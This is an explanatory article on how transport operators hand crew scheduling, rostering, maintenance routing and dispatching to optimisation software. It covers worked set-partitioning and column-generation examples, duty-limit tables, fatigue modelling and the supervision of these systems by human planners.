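# How Transport Operators Hand Scheduling, Crewing, Maintenance and Rerouting Decisions to Software, and How People Supervise It

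## What is being delegated, and in what degree

Airlines, railways and air traffic authorities run their services from plans that set which flights or trains will run and when, which vehicle will work each one, who will crew it, and when each vehicle will come out of service for inspection or repair. On the day, weather, breakdowns and sickness disrupt the plan, and somebody has to change it. Until about 1980, people made most of these decisions with paper, telephones and experience. Since then, operators have handed much of the work to software, but seldom all of it. A person usually sets the rules, reviews the answer, or can overrule it. These decisions are separate from automatic flying or driving, since an autopilot holds an aircraft on course but does not choose its crew or schedule its maintenance.

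### One flight and one train

Airlines plan in a fairly standard order. The MIT lecture notes *Airline Crew Scheduling* (2003) list four steps: choose the flights, assign a type of aircraft to each, route individual aircraft to meet their maintenance requirements, and assign the crews. Grandeau (1995), who visited American Airlines and United Airlines, gives the fullest account of the people behind each step in *The Processes of Airline Operational Control*. Computers already did some of the calculations by then, but a person was still responsible for each decision.

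For an ordinary flight from Dallas to Chicago, the airline's marketing staff used traffic forecasts, rivals' expected services and the existing schedule to decide that the route was worth serving and roughly how often. Schedulers then set exact times, as much as six months before departure. They had to find enough aircraft, crews and gates, and ensure that as many aircraft of each type arrived at every airport as left it. Crew schedulers then built pairings, which are sequences of flights that one crew works from leaving its home base to returning there. Crew members bid, in order of seniority, for month-long packages of pairings and days off, and the result was a roster for each named person.

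Aircraft routers, who generally belonged to the maintenance control centre, strung flights together for each aircraft. In one of Grandeau's examples, an aircraft leaves Dallas, spends its nights in Chicago and Denver, and returns at the end of the third day to Dallas, where mechanics can work on it. If a check is due every 50 flying hours, the string can contain at most 50 hours, and ideally exactly 50, because an early check wastes maintenance.

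The Open Group's *Flight Ops* describes an airline process in which planning ends three days before the day of operation. The schedule then passes to the operations control centre, the room from which an airline or railway runs the current day's service and changes the plan when something goes wrong. A flight dispatcher works out the route and fuel, and in the United States shares legal responsibility for the flight with the captain. In Grandeau's account, about 75 minutes before departure the dispatcher sent the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. The captain either signed for the route and fuel or asked for more fuel. Air traffic managers could still hold the flight at the gate. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that these managers slow flights down or delay them on the ground when too many aircraft are heading for one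 sector, a block of airspace under one team of controllers.

If the incoming aircraft was late or a pilot fell ill, the dispatcher told the operations controllers, who could delay the flight, exchange aircraft or crews, or call on a spare. This work, called disruption recovery, repairs the plan on the day by reassigning vehicles, crews and passengers. It was routine, and Grandeau found it very unusual for an aircraft to fly the full month of flights that its router had planned. When disruption was bad, American cancelled flights in order to start the next morning on schedule, while United flew as many as it could and accepted that the disorder would continue into the following day. Experienced controllers could apply such a preference without writing it down. A solver is a program that searches for the best plan that obeys a stated list of rules. It cannot start until somebody has written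 the preference as a quantity to minimise or maximise, called its objective.

In 1984, Air New Zealand staff made every crewing decision by hand, and six people needed two weeks to build the domestic rosters (Ryan, *Optimization Earns Its Wings*, 2000).

An airline spread decisions about timing, repair and faulty vehicles over several departments, but on the railway one desk handled a good part of them for an ordinary train. *An Analysis of the Job of Railroad Train Dispatcher* (Devoe, 1974) studied the Boston and Maine Railroad in detail and compared it with six other American lines. The chief dispatcher of a division prepared the timetable and had to authorise any train that was not in it. On the day, the train dispatcher decided the order and route of trains over a stretch of line (in Britain much of this work is the signaller's). After coming on duty and reading up on the state of the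 line, the dispatcher let trains forward, either by giving orders over telephone, telegraph or radio or by setting switches and signals from a panel that showed which tracks had trains on them. The dispatcher also gave work crews permission to occupy a track for a fixed period, and watched the paper charts from hot-box detectors, trackside devices that pick up overheated axle bearings. One desk in the study had eight chart recorders.

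### Harm and delay

The people in these offices don't fly aircraft or drive trains, but their decisions affect conditions on the flight deck and the track. A roster helps determine how tired a crew is on its last flight of the day. An aircraft's routing determines how long a worn part stays in service before a mechanic looks at it. Dispatchers and air traffic managers determine how crowded a junction or a sector becomes. *Understanding How Train Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains* (Roth, Malsch and Multer, 2001), which draws on observations at two American dispatching centres, describes good dispatching as critical to both the safety and the efficiency of a railway. It lists protecting people working on and around the track as one of the dispatcher's duties.

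A safety failure occurs when the plan lets a hazard into service, such as an exhausted pilot, a bearing about to seize, a flight with too little fuel, or a repair gang on a track that a train has permission to use. Service failures make people and goods arrive late or not at all, because the crew is in the wrong city, no aircraft is free, or the slower train went first. Waiting does not in itself injure anyone, but service failures can be very large. As many as 60 flights may arrive at a hub airport within an hour to exchange passengers, and a closure there disrupts the whole network.

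Many operating rules prevent a possible safety failure by causing a service failure instead. The American rules that Grandeau quoted in 1995 barred airlines from scheduling a pilot for more than 8 flying hours between rest periods, 30 in any seven days, 100 in a month or 1,000 in a year. When a crew runs out of hours, the airline must find another crew or delay the passengers rather than fly them with a tired one.

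A railway dispatcher's mistake can delay a train or risk a collision, depending on where it happens. Most busy junctions have an interlocking, which connects switches and signals so that nobody can clear two conflicting routes at once. A dispatcher who sends trains through in the wrong order there delays one of them. American railways also have "dark territory", track without signals, where the dispatcher receives no automatic indication of a train's position. The dispatcher keeps trains apart there by giving crews written permission to proceed, and an error in that permission can put two trains on the same track.

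Software inherits this arrangement and its weak points. Programmers give a solver each safety rule as a constraint that the plan must obey, and a solver that works correctly will not return a plan that breaks one. But it checks the constraints against recorded data. If nobody has entered a crew's late arrival last night, the plan can satisfy every constraint and still break the law. A missing rule has the same effect. Limits on duty time also measure tiredness only roughly, because they count hours.

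### Degrees of delegation

The word "automated" doesn't specify how much of crew planning or dispatching an operator has delegated to software. The usual starting point for describing the degree of delegation is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything and ignoring the person. Five degrees are enough for transport operations.

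At the lowest degree of delegation, software or an instrument only displays information. The 1974 hot-box recorder drew a chart, and the dispatcher had to notice the peak, judge it and stop the train.

Software at the next level proposes a plan. Air New Zealand's solvers produce a set of pairings, which the planners then analyse and modify. The planners can lock the parts they like, forbid features they dislike and run the program again.

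With further delegation, the software's answer takes effect as soon as a person approves it. Flight planning at the large American carriers came close to this by the mid-1990s, though a dispatcher still had to file the plan. The computer produced a complete route and fuel load, and the captain accepted the plan or asked for another but did not usually create one. Both this arrangement and the planners' solver count as decision support because a person must accept the proposal before anything happens.

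Under the fourth arrangement, the software acts unless somebody vetoes it. Automatic route setting on British railways sets the route for an approaching train from the timetable, and the signaller steps in only to change it. If the person supervising is busy or misses a message, the software's plan still goes ahead, whereas a plan that needed approval would not.

Finally, the machine acts alone, with no time for a person to intervene. Devoe described automatic train control that stopped a train after it had run past a stop signal, and said the reason for it was to remove the possibility of human failure. The term "automatic execution" covers both this case and the veto arrangement, since in both the software carries out its own decision unless a person intervenes.

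The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the agency's design standard, limits how far up this scale designers should go. It requires that automated systems leave the user in command, because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. It also recommends that users be able to override the system, except when a person would not have enough time to decide. That exception would cover an automatic train stop, but not a crew roster, which planners finish weeks ahead.

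To address the limits of a single scale, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided any task into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The hot-box recorder automated the gathering, and the dispatcher did the rest. A crew solver receives the flight schedule electronically and does nearly all of the analysis and most of the choosing, while staff make the final decision and release the result. An automatic train stop does all four. Calling each of these systems "partly automated" or "fully automated" would hide where in the sequence a person could still catch an error, which is what an operator most needs to know.

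Parasuraman and his co-authors also argued that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and they judged designs first by their effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. Experiments on supervisors have since measured several of these effects. A dispatcher who reads eight charts has a tedious job but knows the state of the trains, and may know much less after software takes over the job and shows only its decisions.

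### From the 1960s to 2026

These offices adopted software unevenly. *Airline Scheduling*, a 1985 overview, covered about twenty years of work by operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning. It described a shift from optimisation alone to a process in which all parts of the airline help build and evaluate the schedule. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 had pushed American carriers towards hubs, where one late aircraft could disrupt many others. In 1980 Southern Railway began using a computer to help plan which train should wait for which. Air New Zealand installed its first crew-planning solver in 1986, and by 2000 the airline was, in Ryan's words, "totally dependent" on optimisation for crew planning and rostering. By 1995 the major American carriers were computing a new flight plan for every flight, every day, instead of relying on standard routes as they once had.

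Railway dispatching seems to have moved more slowly. Some American dispatchers had computer aids by 1998, when Roth and her colleagues did their fieldwork, but dispatchers still listed a planning and scheduling aid among their suggested improvements.

The most quoted figures on current use come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. In late 2026 its chief information and data officer, Macaulay, said in *AI Takes Flight* that 63% of airlines use AI in core operations and 75% use it in customer service. Both figures match those in *The State of Aviation* (2026), a survey by SITA, which supplies information technology to airlines and airports, and very probably come from it. In the survey, the 63% refers to managing disruption, assigning aircraft and tracking crew availability.

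The 63% figure is less solid than it looks. SITA received 39 responses, representing 41 airlines and 28% of the world's passengers, and weighted them by passenger traffic, so the figure is not a simple count of airlines. The question concerned "AI tools or initiatives", so a trial could presumably count as much as a system the control room depends on. The other 37% may also use software, rather than the manual coordination SITA supposes. Macaulay noted that most advanced flight-planning systems already use optimisation engines and that optimisation is nothing new. An airline can build its crew pairings with a solver for decades without calling it AI.

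The figures also can't be used to measure how fast adoption has grown, because they are answers to different questions. SITA compares the 63% with the 28% of airlines that were training AI on their data in 2023 and the 42% that were organising data for AI in 2024. On its website, SITA ends the same series with 83%, because it counts passenger services as well.

SITA describes software that compares several ways of recovering from a disruption and recommends one, but staff still make the decision. Macaulay gave a similar example from American Airlines, which has used a system at its major hubs to assess whether a departing aircraft can wait for connecting passengers without causing a larger disruption later. She was more cautious about fuel, calling the use of AI in flight operations relatively immature, partly because safety-critical work needs repeatable outputs that people can explain.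 However, 40% of airlines in SITA's weighted sample reported using AI to optimise flights in the air.

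## How software builds crew schedules

Crews are an airline's largest cost after fuel, and crew planning was the first part of airline scheduling that operations researchers studied seriously. According to Gopalakrishnan and Johnson's 2005 survey, *Airline Crew Scheduling*, most of the avoidable cost arises when planners build the pairings, before they turn those pairings into rosters for named people. Most of the mathematics also deals with the pairings.

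### Covering every flight once

Planners usually take one type of aircraft at a time, because a pilot normally holds a licence for only one. Each flight could belong to many different pairings, and each pairing has a cost. The planners need a set of pairings that covers every flight exactly once at the least total cost. Mathematicians call this set partitioning, since the chosen pairings divide up the flights with no gaps and no overlaps. Anbil, Forrest and Pulleyblank (1998), in *Column Generation and the Airline Crew Pairing Problem*, set it out in this form:

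minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ

subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ = 1 for every flight i, with every xⱼ equal to 0 or 1

Here cⱼ is the cost of pairing j, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if pairing j includes flight i and 0 otherwise. The solver sets xⱼ to 1 if the plan uses pairing j and to 0 otherwise.

Suppose an airline has four flights, A, B, C and D, and only four legal pairings. AD costs 3, BC costs 9, and AB and CD cost 5 each. A planner who takes the cheapest pairing first will choose AD. Only BC can then cover the two remaining flights, so the plan costs 12. AB and CD together cover the same four flights for 10. This is easy to see with four flights, but with several hundred a planner can't tell by inspection which cheap pairing will force an expensive one later.

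At a real airline, most of a pairing's cost is pay, which doesn't depend only on flying time. Under the typical American values in Gopalakrishnan and Johnson's survey, a crew is paid the largest of several totals, including five hours for each day of duty and two-sevenths of the time away from base. A short two-day trip with three hours' flying a day therefore costs ten hours' pay for six hours in the air. The solver looks for plans with as few of these extra paid hours as possible.

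The program applies the legal and contractual rules as it builds each pairing and discards any pairing that breaks them, so the rules don't appear in the formula. Anbil and colleagues describe a large American carrier that allowed at most four days in a trip, and at most eight hours' flying and one change of aircraft in a duty. It also required nine hours' rest in certain cases, which planners could shorten to eight and a half if the following rest lasted at least ten and a half. A rule like this is awkward to write as an equation but easy for a program to check against a finished pairing.

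Sometimes a crew has to travel as passengers to reach its next flight, which airlines call deadheading. One way to allow this is to replace "= 1" in the formula with "at least 1", so that a flight can carry a second crew as passengers.

### Putting a price on each flight

The formula requires a list of every legal pairing, which is impossible to produce for a large fleet. Anbil and colleagues counted about a million pairings for the 251 flights of American's Boeing 757s, and put the number at 100 trillion for the 773 flights of United's 737s. Airlines with hubs have especially many possible pairings, because a crew that lands at a hub could continue on any of dozens of departures.

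Column generation avoids listing every possible pairing by creating pairings only when they look useful. The name comes from the table of numbers that the solver works on, in which each pairing is a column. The solver starts with a small set of pairings that covers all the flights, and finds the cheapest combination. This calculation also gives each flight a price, which is roughly the cost of covering it in the current plan. The solver then searches for a legal pairing that costs less than the combined prices of its flights. A pairing's cost minus those prices is its reduced cost, and a negative reduced cost means that adding the pairing could make the plan cheaper.

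In the four-flight example, suppose the solver has so far created only AD and BC, so its plan costs 12. Flight prices of A = 1, B = 5, C = 4 and D = 2 fit that plan.

| Pairing | Cost | Combined flight prices | Reduced cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| BC | 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0 |
| AB | 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | −1 |
| CD | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | −1 |

Both missing pairings, AB and CD, are worth adding. Other prices would also have fitted the plan, but they must add up to 12, and AB and CD together cost only 10. With any such prices, at least one of the two pairings would have a negative reduced cost, and the solver would find it.

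With all four pairings available, the solver switches to AB and CD. The prices also change, for instance to A = 1, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 2, and no pairing now costs less than its flights' combined prices. Every plan has to cover all four flights, whose prices add up to 10, so no plan can cost less than 10. In a large problem, the solver can use the same test to establish that no pairing it has yet to create could improve the answer.

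A program doesn't need the full list to search for a new pairing either. United's 737 fleet had 100 trillion possible pairings but only 568,000 possible one-day duties. The program can link these duties into a network through overnight rests, so that every pairing is a path that starts and ends at the same crew base. It subtracts each flight's price from the cost of the duties that contain it, so the cheapest path is the pairing with the lowest reduced cost.

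The fast calculation behind the flight prices can produce a plan that uses fractions of pairings. For example, if three pairings each cover a different two of three flights, half of each pairing covers every flight once, but no crew can fly half a trip. To remove the fractions, Anbil and colleagues looked for two flights that the plan nearly always gave to the same crew in succession. They joined the two into a single flight, solved the smaller problem, and repeated the process until the plan used only whole pairings. Such choices can rule out the best plan, so for the largest fleets airlines usually accept one that is close to it.

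### Buses first, then airlines

Some of the earliest attempts to schedule by computer were for buses. In 1967 Anthony Wren of Leeds University received a £5,000 grant to develop a scheduling program. At the time, completely revising a large network's schedules took more than six months, according to Commercial Motor's *University computer goes to work to produce cheaper, speedier timetabling*.

Early programs often produced worse schedules than people did. In *Computer crew scheduling*, Hayes described how Coventry's bus department had the National Computer Centre try to reproduce its Sunday duties in 1970. The program needed about 56 duties, while the department's own schedulers had needed 52. A different firm later produced usable weekday duties within three weeks of receiving the data. It charged just under £3,000 for the whole job, compared with about £1,600 for doing the work by hand.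 However, the schedulers would have taken another six weeks, and that delay in converting buses to one-man operation would have cost Coventry nearly £10,000.

American bus operators had reason to try scheduling software because their schedulers were 55 years old on average and few young people wanted a job with such a long apprenticeship. TR News' *RUCUS* (1985) reports that in tests in Akron, Baltimore and San Diego, a federally sponsored program produced schedules that needed about 2% fewer paid driver hours than the manual ones. The program went into full operation in Syracuse in 1975, and the 25 agencies using it or similar software later estimated their combined savings at about $3.3 million a year.

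Airlines were buying crew-scheduling programs by the 1970s. Jerry Rubin of IBM developed one called TPACS, which IBM sold to nine major US airlines. It started from a complete plan and improved it piece by piece. American Airlines built its own program, TRIP, on the same idea. TRIP took about five pairings out of the plan, listed every legal pairing that their flights could form, kept the cheapest combination, then repeated this with another five. The plan could never get worse, and planners could stop the program whenever they liked, but it could get stuck before reaching the best plan. In the four-flight example, the method finds the better plan only if it happens to take out AD and BC together.

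Even so, *Recent Advances in Crew-Pairing Optimization at American Airlines* (1991) reports that the pairing program saved American more than $20 million a year, and that American had sold TRIP to ten major airlines and one railroad. Around 1990, American had more than 25,000 pilots and flight attendants, over 600 aircraft and crew costs above $1.3 billion a year, according to its own description, quoted on a University of Washington course slide. It had run the program for about 6,000 hours of computer time during 1989 and 1990.

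*Flight Crew Scheduling* (Graves, McBride and colleagues, 1993) describes United's system, which had to handle fleets with 300 to 1,700 flights a day. The system improved the plan by alternating between two parts, one that generated candidate pairings and one that chose among them. It saved United $16 million a year. United also wanted quick answers when the flight schedule changed, which manual planning could not give.

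Air New Zealand started with purely manual planning and went further than either, automating every stage of crew planning. When Ryan first approached the airline, a senior manager told him that larger carriers had tried and failed. Two attempts to automate domestic rosters failed in the late 1980s, before a doctoral project solved the problem for flight attendants in 1993. By 2000 the optimisation runs for those rosters took less than an hour in total, and the whole job took under four person-days, a small fraction of the manual effort. *Optimized Crew Scheduling at Air New Zealand* (2001) reports that eight systems built between 1986 and 1999 together saved NZ$15.655 million a year.

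Most of these figures come from people who built or bought the systems, so they may well overstate the savings. The reported savings are roughly similar in size. American saved about 1.5% of its crew costs, and the bus agencies reported saving between 1% and 3% of operating costs. Such a small percentage would hardly justify the effort in a small firm, but large carriers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on crews.

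Railways and some large bus operators adopted scheduling software later. When Wren, Kwan and Parker searched the literature for *Scheduling Of Rail Driver Duties*, they found feasibility studies but no practical system for train drivers, although bus operators already had about fifteen years' experience with such software. Los Angeles, with 4,500 bus drivers and 16,000 trips a day, still did most of its scheduling on paper until 2003, and its schedulers kept much of the information in their heads (Heard, 2003, *Pieces of a Puzzle*).

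### From pairings to named people

A finished set of pairings covers every flight but doesn't assign them to individual crew members. A Linköping University (2019) lecture describes the two main ways of doing this. In the American tradition, crew members bid for ready-made monthly schedules, known as bidlines. In the European tradition, a solver builds a personal roster for each crew member. In a hybrid method, preferential bidding, crew members bid for features such as particular flights or days off, and the solver then builds their rosters, taking seniority into account.

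Personal rostering has almost the same mathematical form as pairing. Each column is now a complete month's work for one person, and the solver must choose one column per person so that the chosen columns together cover every pairing. The objective differs because the airline has already fixed the flights, the pairings and usually the number of crew, so it has much less money left to save. *Accelerated windowing for the crew rostering problem with machine learning* (Racette, Quesnel and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which pilots attach weights to the flights and short vacations they would like, and the solver maximises the total weight of the wishes it grants. Each pilot has a similar total weight to distribute, so nobody gains by asking for everything.

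Scheduling software can apply seniority strictly. Ryan describes a procedure at Air New Zealand that breaks a junior pilot's bid whenever this lets the solver satisfy a more senior pilot's bid. The usual methods at other airlines built rosters one at a time in seniority order, and could not guarantee satisfying as many senior bids as possible. Air New Zealand used a different system, intended to be fair, for its international flight attendants. Another program made sure that flights had attendants who spoke the required languages.

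Cabin crew are generally harder to plan for than pilots. In a 2021 review also titled *Airline Crew Scheduling*, Wen and colleagues point out that flight attendants can work on several types of aircraft, so planners can't split the problem by aircraft type. The number of attendants needed also varies with the aircraft and its cabin layout. At Air New Zealand, part of a crew that arrived on a Boeing 747 might continue on a 767 while the others travelled as passengers or joined another crew.

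By 2004, British Airways, KLM, Iberia, Alitalia, SAS and the German railway Deutsche Bahn were using a commercial rostering system called Carmen, according to *Airline Crew Rostering* (Kohl and Karisch, 2004). Kohl and Karisch helped to develop the system.

### What planners still do

People have to give the software its rules, which proved difficult because many were unwritten. Before Coventry could use a program, its managers had to set out 55 major constraints, including some informal understandings with the unions.

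Wren's group at Leeds also struggled for years to learn all the rules its schedules had to follow. Wren, Fores and colleagues (2003), in *A Flexible System for Scheduling Drivers*, recall spending about two years on schedules for Leeds City Transport, then learning that the schedules broke rules nobody had mentioned. The managers explained that they hadn't wanted to discourage the researchers by listing all the difficulties at once. In Dublin, in the 1970s, the schedulers said that a driver could spend at most four and a half hours at the wheel without a break. When pressed, they conceded that the absolute maximum was four hours and 45 minutes. The researchers then found a stretch of five hours and seven minutes in the existing schedules. They made that the limit and added a penalty to any stretch longer than four and a half hours.

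A penalty is an artificial cost added to a plan's score to discourage the solver from choosing it without forbidding it. Planners use penalties for soft rules, which a plan may break. Suppose crews dislike the overnight stop in pairing AB, and a planner adds a penalty of 3 to it. The plan with AB and CD now scores 13, so the solver returns to AD and BC at 12. The airline will pay 2 more in real money to spare its crews that stop. With a penalty of 1, the solver would have kept AB. The planner who sets the penalty is therefore deciding how much the crews' comfort is worth.

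Planners also run the program many times. At Air New Zealand, the solvers could find many plans of nearly equal cost, some of which the staff much preferred. The solvers took less than five minutes on a Boeing 747 pilot problem that took two days or more by hand, so the airline could compare the crew costs of several proposed flight schedules before publishing one. Managers can also use the Leeds program in negotiations to calculate what a proposed change in drivers' conditions would cost.

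People repair the schedule after the software produces it. The system that Anbil and colleagues described let schedulers change its solutions by hand and kept a database of good past plans as starting points for the next run. In the Leeds program, a scheduler can lock in a whole shift before a run, even one that breaks the recorded rules, because sometimes no legal shift covers the work and the operator needs an exemption. When a flight moved by a few minutes, Air New Zealand's program looked for a new plan with as few changes as possible. A solver that considered only cost might rearrange trips across the network for a tiny saving. Repairing the plan on the day of operation is a separate problem, in which an answer must be found in minutes instead of hours.

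Building crew schedules with software takes fewer people than building them by hand. Air New Zealand's rostering staff fell from 18 in 1987 to eight in 2000, while its fleet and network grew. Those who remained managed data and handled training, absences and late requests. Because the program contained the scheduling rules, the airline relied less on the few experts who knew them all. A mistake in the program's rules is now more serious, since it can affect every roster and fewer people are left who would notice it.

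Unions helped write the objective as well as the constraints. The flight attendants' union at Air New Zealand defined what made a good roster, and the developers built that definition into the solver. Complaints went to crew representatives, who judged whether the roster was at fault. The airline could accommodate the union's definition because many different rosters covered the same work with the same number of people. In 1989 the new system proved able to produce better rosters with 5% fewer flight attendants.

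### Choosing what counts as a good plan

An American manual for transit schedulers from the National Academies Press puts compliance with the labour agreement and the law first in planning drivers' work, and efficiency second. Each operator has to define efficiency for itself, and once a solver can find a nearly optimal plan for almost any objective, that definition largely determines the plan.

Netherlands Railways' 6,500 drivers and conductors held nationwide strikes in 2001 over how their duties were put together. Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues (2005), in *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways*, used a solver to help develop an alternative set of rules, known as Sharing-Sweet-and-Sour, which gave staff more of the variety they had asked for. The plans also cost about $4.8 million (1.2%) less a year, and trains became more punctual. Because staff objected to the rules themselves,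 a faster program could not have settled the dispute, but the solver could calculate what new rules would cost before anyone agreed to them.

*The Fair Periodic Assignment Problem* (2025) examines repeating rosters and treats a roster as fair if every worker rotates through the same set of tasks. A fair roster can need more workers than one in which each person keeps a fixed share of the work. The paper provides algorithms that find the smallest workforce for a fair roster, so an operator can see how many extra people fairness requires. Management and staff still have to decide whether to pay for them.

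The size of a penalty can have effects that are easy to miss. Racette and colleagues set a penalty of 100 for each flight left to a reserve pilot and 1,000,000 for each day off that the airline had promised and then taken away. Their larger test fleet had 7,765 flights in the month, so on those penalties alone, taking away one promised day off adds a larger penalty than leaving every flight to reserves. They chose the figure to make days off almost untouchable, but a planner who typed one zero too many could create a similar priority by accident, and the solver would then optimize for the wrong objective.

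Solvers also optimise only what the objective includes. Thiel argued in a thesis on airline crews that researchers had optimised most cost factors as far as possible but given little attention to who flies with whom. Misunderstandings between unfamiliar colleagues can affect safety in the cockpit, but a solver that counts only pay and hotel rooms treats every legal combination of pilots as equally good. More broadly, Wen and colleagues write that airlines have in recent years begun to accept higher planned costs for schedules that hold up better when flights run late.

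### Machine learning inside the solver

Recent work has mostly used machine learning to make existing solvers faster. Racette and colleagues trained a neural network with only 77 weights to build a rough monthly roster by assigning pairings day by day. A conventional solver then improved the roster ten days at a time while holding the rest fixed. They tested the method on two fleets with 239 and 322 pilots in the original data. It was more than ten times as fast as the commercial solver GENCOL, and its results were on average less than 1% worse than GENCOL's. GENCOL's search is also incomplete, so its rosters may not be the best possible. The flights came from a real airline's data, but the researchers generated the pilots' preferences.

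In *Beyond Decoupled Decisions* (November 2026), Li, Lei and colleagues applied learning to column generation itself. Their program uses records of earlier runs to learn the order in which to explore partly built routes and which new columns to keep. It reduced computing time on airline crew pairing by 35–45%. The solver still finishes with an exact search for any remaining column with a negative reduced cost, so poor choices by the learned part can slow the solver but can't make it stop too early. However, most of their tests were on delivery routes with no more than 60 customers, a far smaller problem than a major airline's.

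Learned pairing generation has apparently reached the market. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark for programs written by language models, describes it as an integral part of commercial solvers from Jeppesen and Sabre, two large suppliers of airline software. The benchmark belongs to a newer line of research, in which a language model writes the search program instead of guiding an existing one. *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026) also uses crew pairing as a test problem. Such a program may find a cheap plan quickly, but unless it also calculates something like the flight prices, planners can't tell how much cheaper the best plan would be.

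## Fatigue rules and spare capacity in automated rosters

Limits on crew duty are meant to keep tired people out of the cockpit, but a roster can meet all of them and still exhaust the crew. It can also leave the airline so little spare time that one bad day disrupts the whole network.

### Writing a duty limit into the program

In the United States, the longest duty that an airline may schedule for a crew without relief pilots depends on when the duty starts and how many flights it contains. eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, part of the federal aviation regulations, includes these limits, in hours:

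| Start of duty | 1 or 2 flights | 4 flights | 5 flights | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–03:59 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 06:00–06:59 | 13 | 12 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 07:00–11:59 | 14 | 13 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 17:00–21:59 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 23:00–23:59 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The FAA's regulation (2024) forbids an airline to assign a longer scheduled duty and a crew member to accept one. If a duty starts at time s, ends at time e and contains n flights, the program checks that

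e − s ≤ D(s, n)

where D is the entry in the table. A crew that reports at 06:30 for five flights must finish by 18:00. If the same crew reports at 07:00, it can work until 19:30, so starting half an hour later allows an extra hour of duty.

The programmer also has to define each term as the law does. In ALPA's *FTDT Calculator*, a tool from the American pilots' union, a trip as a passenger counts as duty but not as one of the pilot's flights. The calculator takes 30 minutes off the maximum duty time if the pilot has not adjusted to the time zone. It separately limits flying to eight or nine hours, depending on when the pilot reports for duty.

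The program checks minimum rest by confirming that the gap between two duties is long enough. Cumulative limits need more data, because the program must add up a pilot's hours over every week, month or year the rule covers. Under a limit of 100 flying hours a month, a pilot who has flown 95 can't take a pairing with six more flying hours, even if the pairing is legal in itself. The solver can therefore check most duty and rest limits when it builds pairings, but cumulative limits only when it assigns those pairings to individual pilots.

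### Legal but tiring

A duty limit rules out illegal plans but treats all legal ones alike. If the limit is 12.5 hours, a duty of 12 hours and 25 minutes passes just as an eight-hour duty does. The solver then chooses between them on cost, which usually favours the longer one.

Suppose a day's flights from one base add up to 60 hours of duty. Five crews can cover them in 12 hours each, or six in 10. The sixth crew adds another day's guaranteed pay, so the solver will use five unless the planners have put a value on shorter days. Real timetables don't divide so neatly, and many duties end well below the limit, but cost always favours fuller days.

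In *The Best Rest* (2010), Hellerström, Eriksson and colleagues at Boeing and its software subsidiary, Jeppesen, ran an optimiser on the short-haul timetables of China Southern, Lufthansa and Northwest under the European, American and Chinese duty rules of the time. All three sets of rules allowed daytime rest periods in which pilots would struggle to sleep, and maximum-length duties that ended close to midnight. The researchers also describe a stress test that rewards the optimiser for finding the most tiring schedule the rules permit. They write that duty limits create an "illusion of safety", because people assume any flight within the limits is safe.

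The American rules did worst in that comparison, partly because they had no real limit on duty time. The FAA replaced them for passenger airlines in 2012 with rules that allow longer duties by day than by night. A later study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre supported the current European approach, according to ASDNews' *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation for Aircrew Members* (2025). However, a literature review for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, had found no relevant studies of daytime duties longer than 13 hours, so regulators have had to set some limits with little direct evidence.

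### Predicting how tired a crew will be

Biomathematical fatigue models use work and sleep times to estimate how sleepy an average person will be at a given hour. *Validating and Extending the Three Process Model of Alertness in Airline Operations* (Ingre, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2014) tested one of the best-known models on aircrew.

The model starts from a person's alertness on waking, S₀, which is about 14 after a full sleep. After t hours awake, alertness has fallen to

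S = 2.4 + (S₀ − 2.4)e^(−0.0353t)

Sleep raises S again, towards a ceiling of 14.3. A short night ends this recovery early, so the person starts the next day with a lower S. The model thus carries sleep debt from one day to the next.

It then adds the effect of the body clock at hour h of the day:

C = 2.5 cos(2π(h − 16.8)/24)

This adds 2.5 points shortly before 17:00 and subtracts 2.5 shortly before 05:00. The last step converts the total into a rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The conversion that best fitted the aircrew's own ratings was 10.19 − 0.47(S + C). For three pilots who each woke with S₀ = 14, the model predicts the following:

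| Pilot | Hours awake | S | C | S + C | Predicted sleepiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woke at 06:00, lands at 16:00 | 10 | 10.55 | +2.45 | 13.00 | 4.1 |
| Woke at 18:00, lands at 04:00 | 10 | 10.55 | −2.45 | 8.10 | 6.4 |
| Woke at 08:00, lands at 04:00 | 20 | 8.13 | −2.45 | 5.68 | 7.5 |

The pilots who land at 04:00 could have worked identical duties, but one is predicted to be a point sleepier because of when they slept. If the pilot who woke at 18:00 had slept badly during the day and started from 12 instead of 14, the predicted rating would rise from 6.4 to 7.0. Ingre and colleagues class ratings of 7 and above as severe sleepiness.

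The model was compared with 8,040 ratings that 136 aircrew entered in a phone app. For ratings made in the home time zone, using each person's average as the prediction gave a typical error of 1.66 points. The model reduced this to 1.42, accounting for about a quarter of the remaining variance. That is useful for comparing two rosters for a large group, but it leaves a lot unexplained about a single pilot on a given night. People also differed consistently from each other, so a planner would have to add about 1.1 points to the average prediction to cover 90% of them. This would raise the prediction for the pilot in the middle row from 6.4 to about 7.5.

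Planners don't know when a pilot will sleep several weeks from now, so the model has to estimate that too. Using estimated sleep increased the typical error only slightly, to 1.46. But the participants were volunteers and may not have been typical of airline crews.

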